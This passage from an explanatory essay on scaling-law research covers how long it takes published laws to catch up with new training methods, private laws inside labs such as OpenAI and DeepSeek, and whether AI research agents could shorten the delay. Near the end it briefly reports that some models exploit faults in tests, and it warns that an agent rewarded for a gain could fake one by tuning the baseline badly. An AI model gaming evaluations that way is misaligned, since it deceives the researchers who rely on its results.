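Suppose that a new method with this property only matches the old one at 10^16 FLOP, and that a team's bad implementation needs ten times the compute it should. At 10^16 FLOP, the new method then appears to need ten times as much compute as the old one. Its advantage has to grow tenfold to make up for the bad implementation, and that growth requires 10^(1/0.39), or about 370, times the compute. The team would have to test at nearly 4 × 10^18 FLOP to see the two methods perform equally.

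Multi-query attention reduces the memory that a transformer's attention layers need. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its benefits were not obvious in 2019 because its developers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern. It became important as models grew. Layer normalisation, by contrast, showed its benefits across model sizes.

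A small test can also overstate how well a method works at larger scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that removing poor text helps when compute is small but helps less as compute grows, until training on unfiltered data is best.

This makes useful changes harder to find as well as to measure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may do worse than the existing method at small scale and better at large scale, so limited compute could keep researchers from discovering them. In 2022, Clark and colleagues recommended testing any new router at several model sizes and numbers of experts. A comparison at one size measures the gain at that size but not how the gain changes with size.

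### Laws inside laboratories

The lags in the table are intervals between publications, and a laboratory can know a law well before it publishes it. Kaplan and colleagues say they finished their work before a similar study by Rosenfeld and colleagues appeared in 2019. OpenAI showed a chart of o1's accuracy against training compute when it announced the model, a year before anyone published laws for that kind of training.

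OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (March 2023) gave the clearest public evidence that a company had a working scaling law it kept private. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But the report gave compute only relative to GPT-4's and omitted model sizes, so outsiders could not use the law.

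DeepSeek published much more in 2024. Zheng and colleagues credit it with measuring the best performance possible on a given budget, the best way to divide that budget, and the best training settings. DeepSeek also tested its predictions on larger runs, which Zheng and colleagues say the 2020 and 2022 studies did not do. To reduce noise, it fitted its laws to every setting whose loss was within 0.25% of the lowest. Its exponent for the best model size was higher than the one Porian and colleagues found on the same text collection, so a developer's private law may differ from the public one even when both teams measured carefully.

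For an outside forecaster, the time before a law was published is best read as an upper limit on how long the leading developers lacked one. The absence of a public law for reinforcement learning in early 2025 was weak evidence that OpenAI could not predict its own results. Outsiders can partly make up for not seeing private research by following trends in the scores of released models, which reflect developers' private knowledge without revealing it, but these trends give little warning when a private discovery changes the rate of improvement.

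Unpublished scaling laws can also be wrong. Different laboratories trained GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, all on far too few tokens for their size. If any of these laboratories knew a better rule at the time, it did not use it.

### Research by AI agents

AI agents could shorten the lag if it comes mostly from limited labour and attention. Much of a scaling study consists of short, similar training runs whose results a program can check. Each full scaling run by Gundlach and colleagues took about 12 hours, and the hard work was writing code, tuning each model family and noticing failed runs. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at more than a third of research tasks that take people two to eight hours. Even at that success rate, an agent could make it worthwhile to run a comparison that no researcher would spend months on.

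Forethought's August 2026 note, by Tillman, gives another reason for optimism, which is that larger experiments make a method's advantage easier to see when that advantage grows with scale. In Tillman's example, a badly built transformer in 2026 would still beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 instead of 1,000, so discovering the transformer would take less skill than in 2017. More compute per experiment can therefore replace some of the judgement researchers now supply.

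By the same argument, methods could change faster. Tillman describes a pool of possible improvements that grows with compute, because some become useful only above a certain scale. Agents with larger budgets would have more improvements to choose from, and a law fitted to one method might be out of date before anyone tested it. METR has estimated that Anthropic's use of AI in research caused most of a recent acceleration in its models, though METR called that share very uncertain.

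The lag fell by about 60% in months but only about 30% when measured in doublings of the length of task that models can complete. The lag before the first transformer law was 31 months, or 4.4 doublings at METR's first estimate of seven months per doubling. The lag before the first reinforcement learning laws was 12 to 13 months, or about 3.1 doublings at the later estimate of four months. This comparison assumes that the seven-month rate also held before 2019, when METR's series begins.

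If compute stops growing, measurement could keep up with new methods. Using figures from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that training efficiency doubled about every 7 months as budgets rose, but only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the gain at constant compute came from the move to transformers. If that pattern holds, agents with a fixed compute budget would find new methods slowly. Tillman cautions that the past may be a poor guide, because larger budgets could open up improvements unlike any found so far. He also considers it likely, but unproven, that reinforcement learning depends on scale.

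Agents have so far been weakest at the part of the work that caused the longest avoidable delays. To find the errors of 2020 and 2022, researchers had to ask which fixed quantity they should have varied, and METR found models poor at the related task of designing evaluations. Some models also exploit faults in tests, which is especially dangerous in a scaling study. An agent rewarded for finding a gain could produce one by tuning the older method badly, and the fitted curve might still look smooth.

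Agents are therefore more likely to shorten the time to a first law than the time to a reliable one. Finding a first law takes many routine runs, but finding a reliable one takes well-chosen variables and a test well beyond the fitted range. That test requires a large training run, however quickly an agent writes the code. Khatri and colleagues needed 100,000 GPU-hours for a single run that only doubled the compute in their fit. Leading developers can most easily afford such tests, so automation may shorten their private lag well before it shortens the public one.
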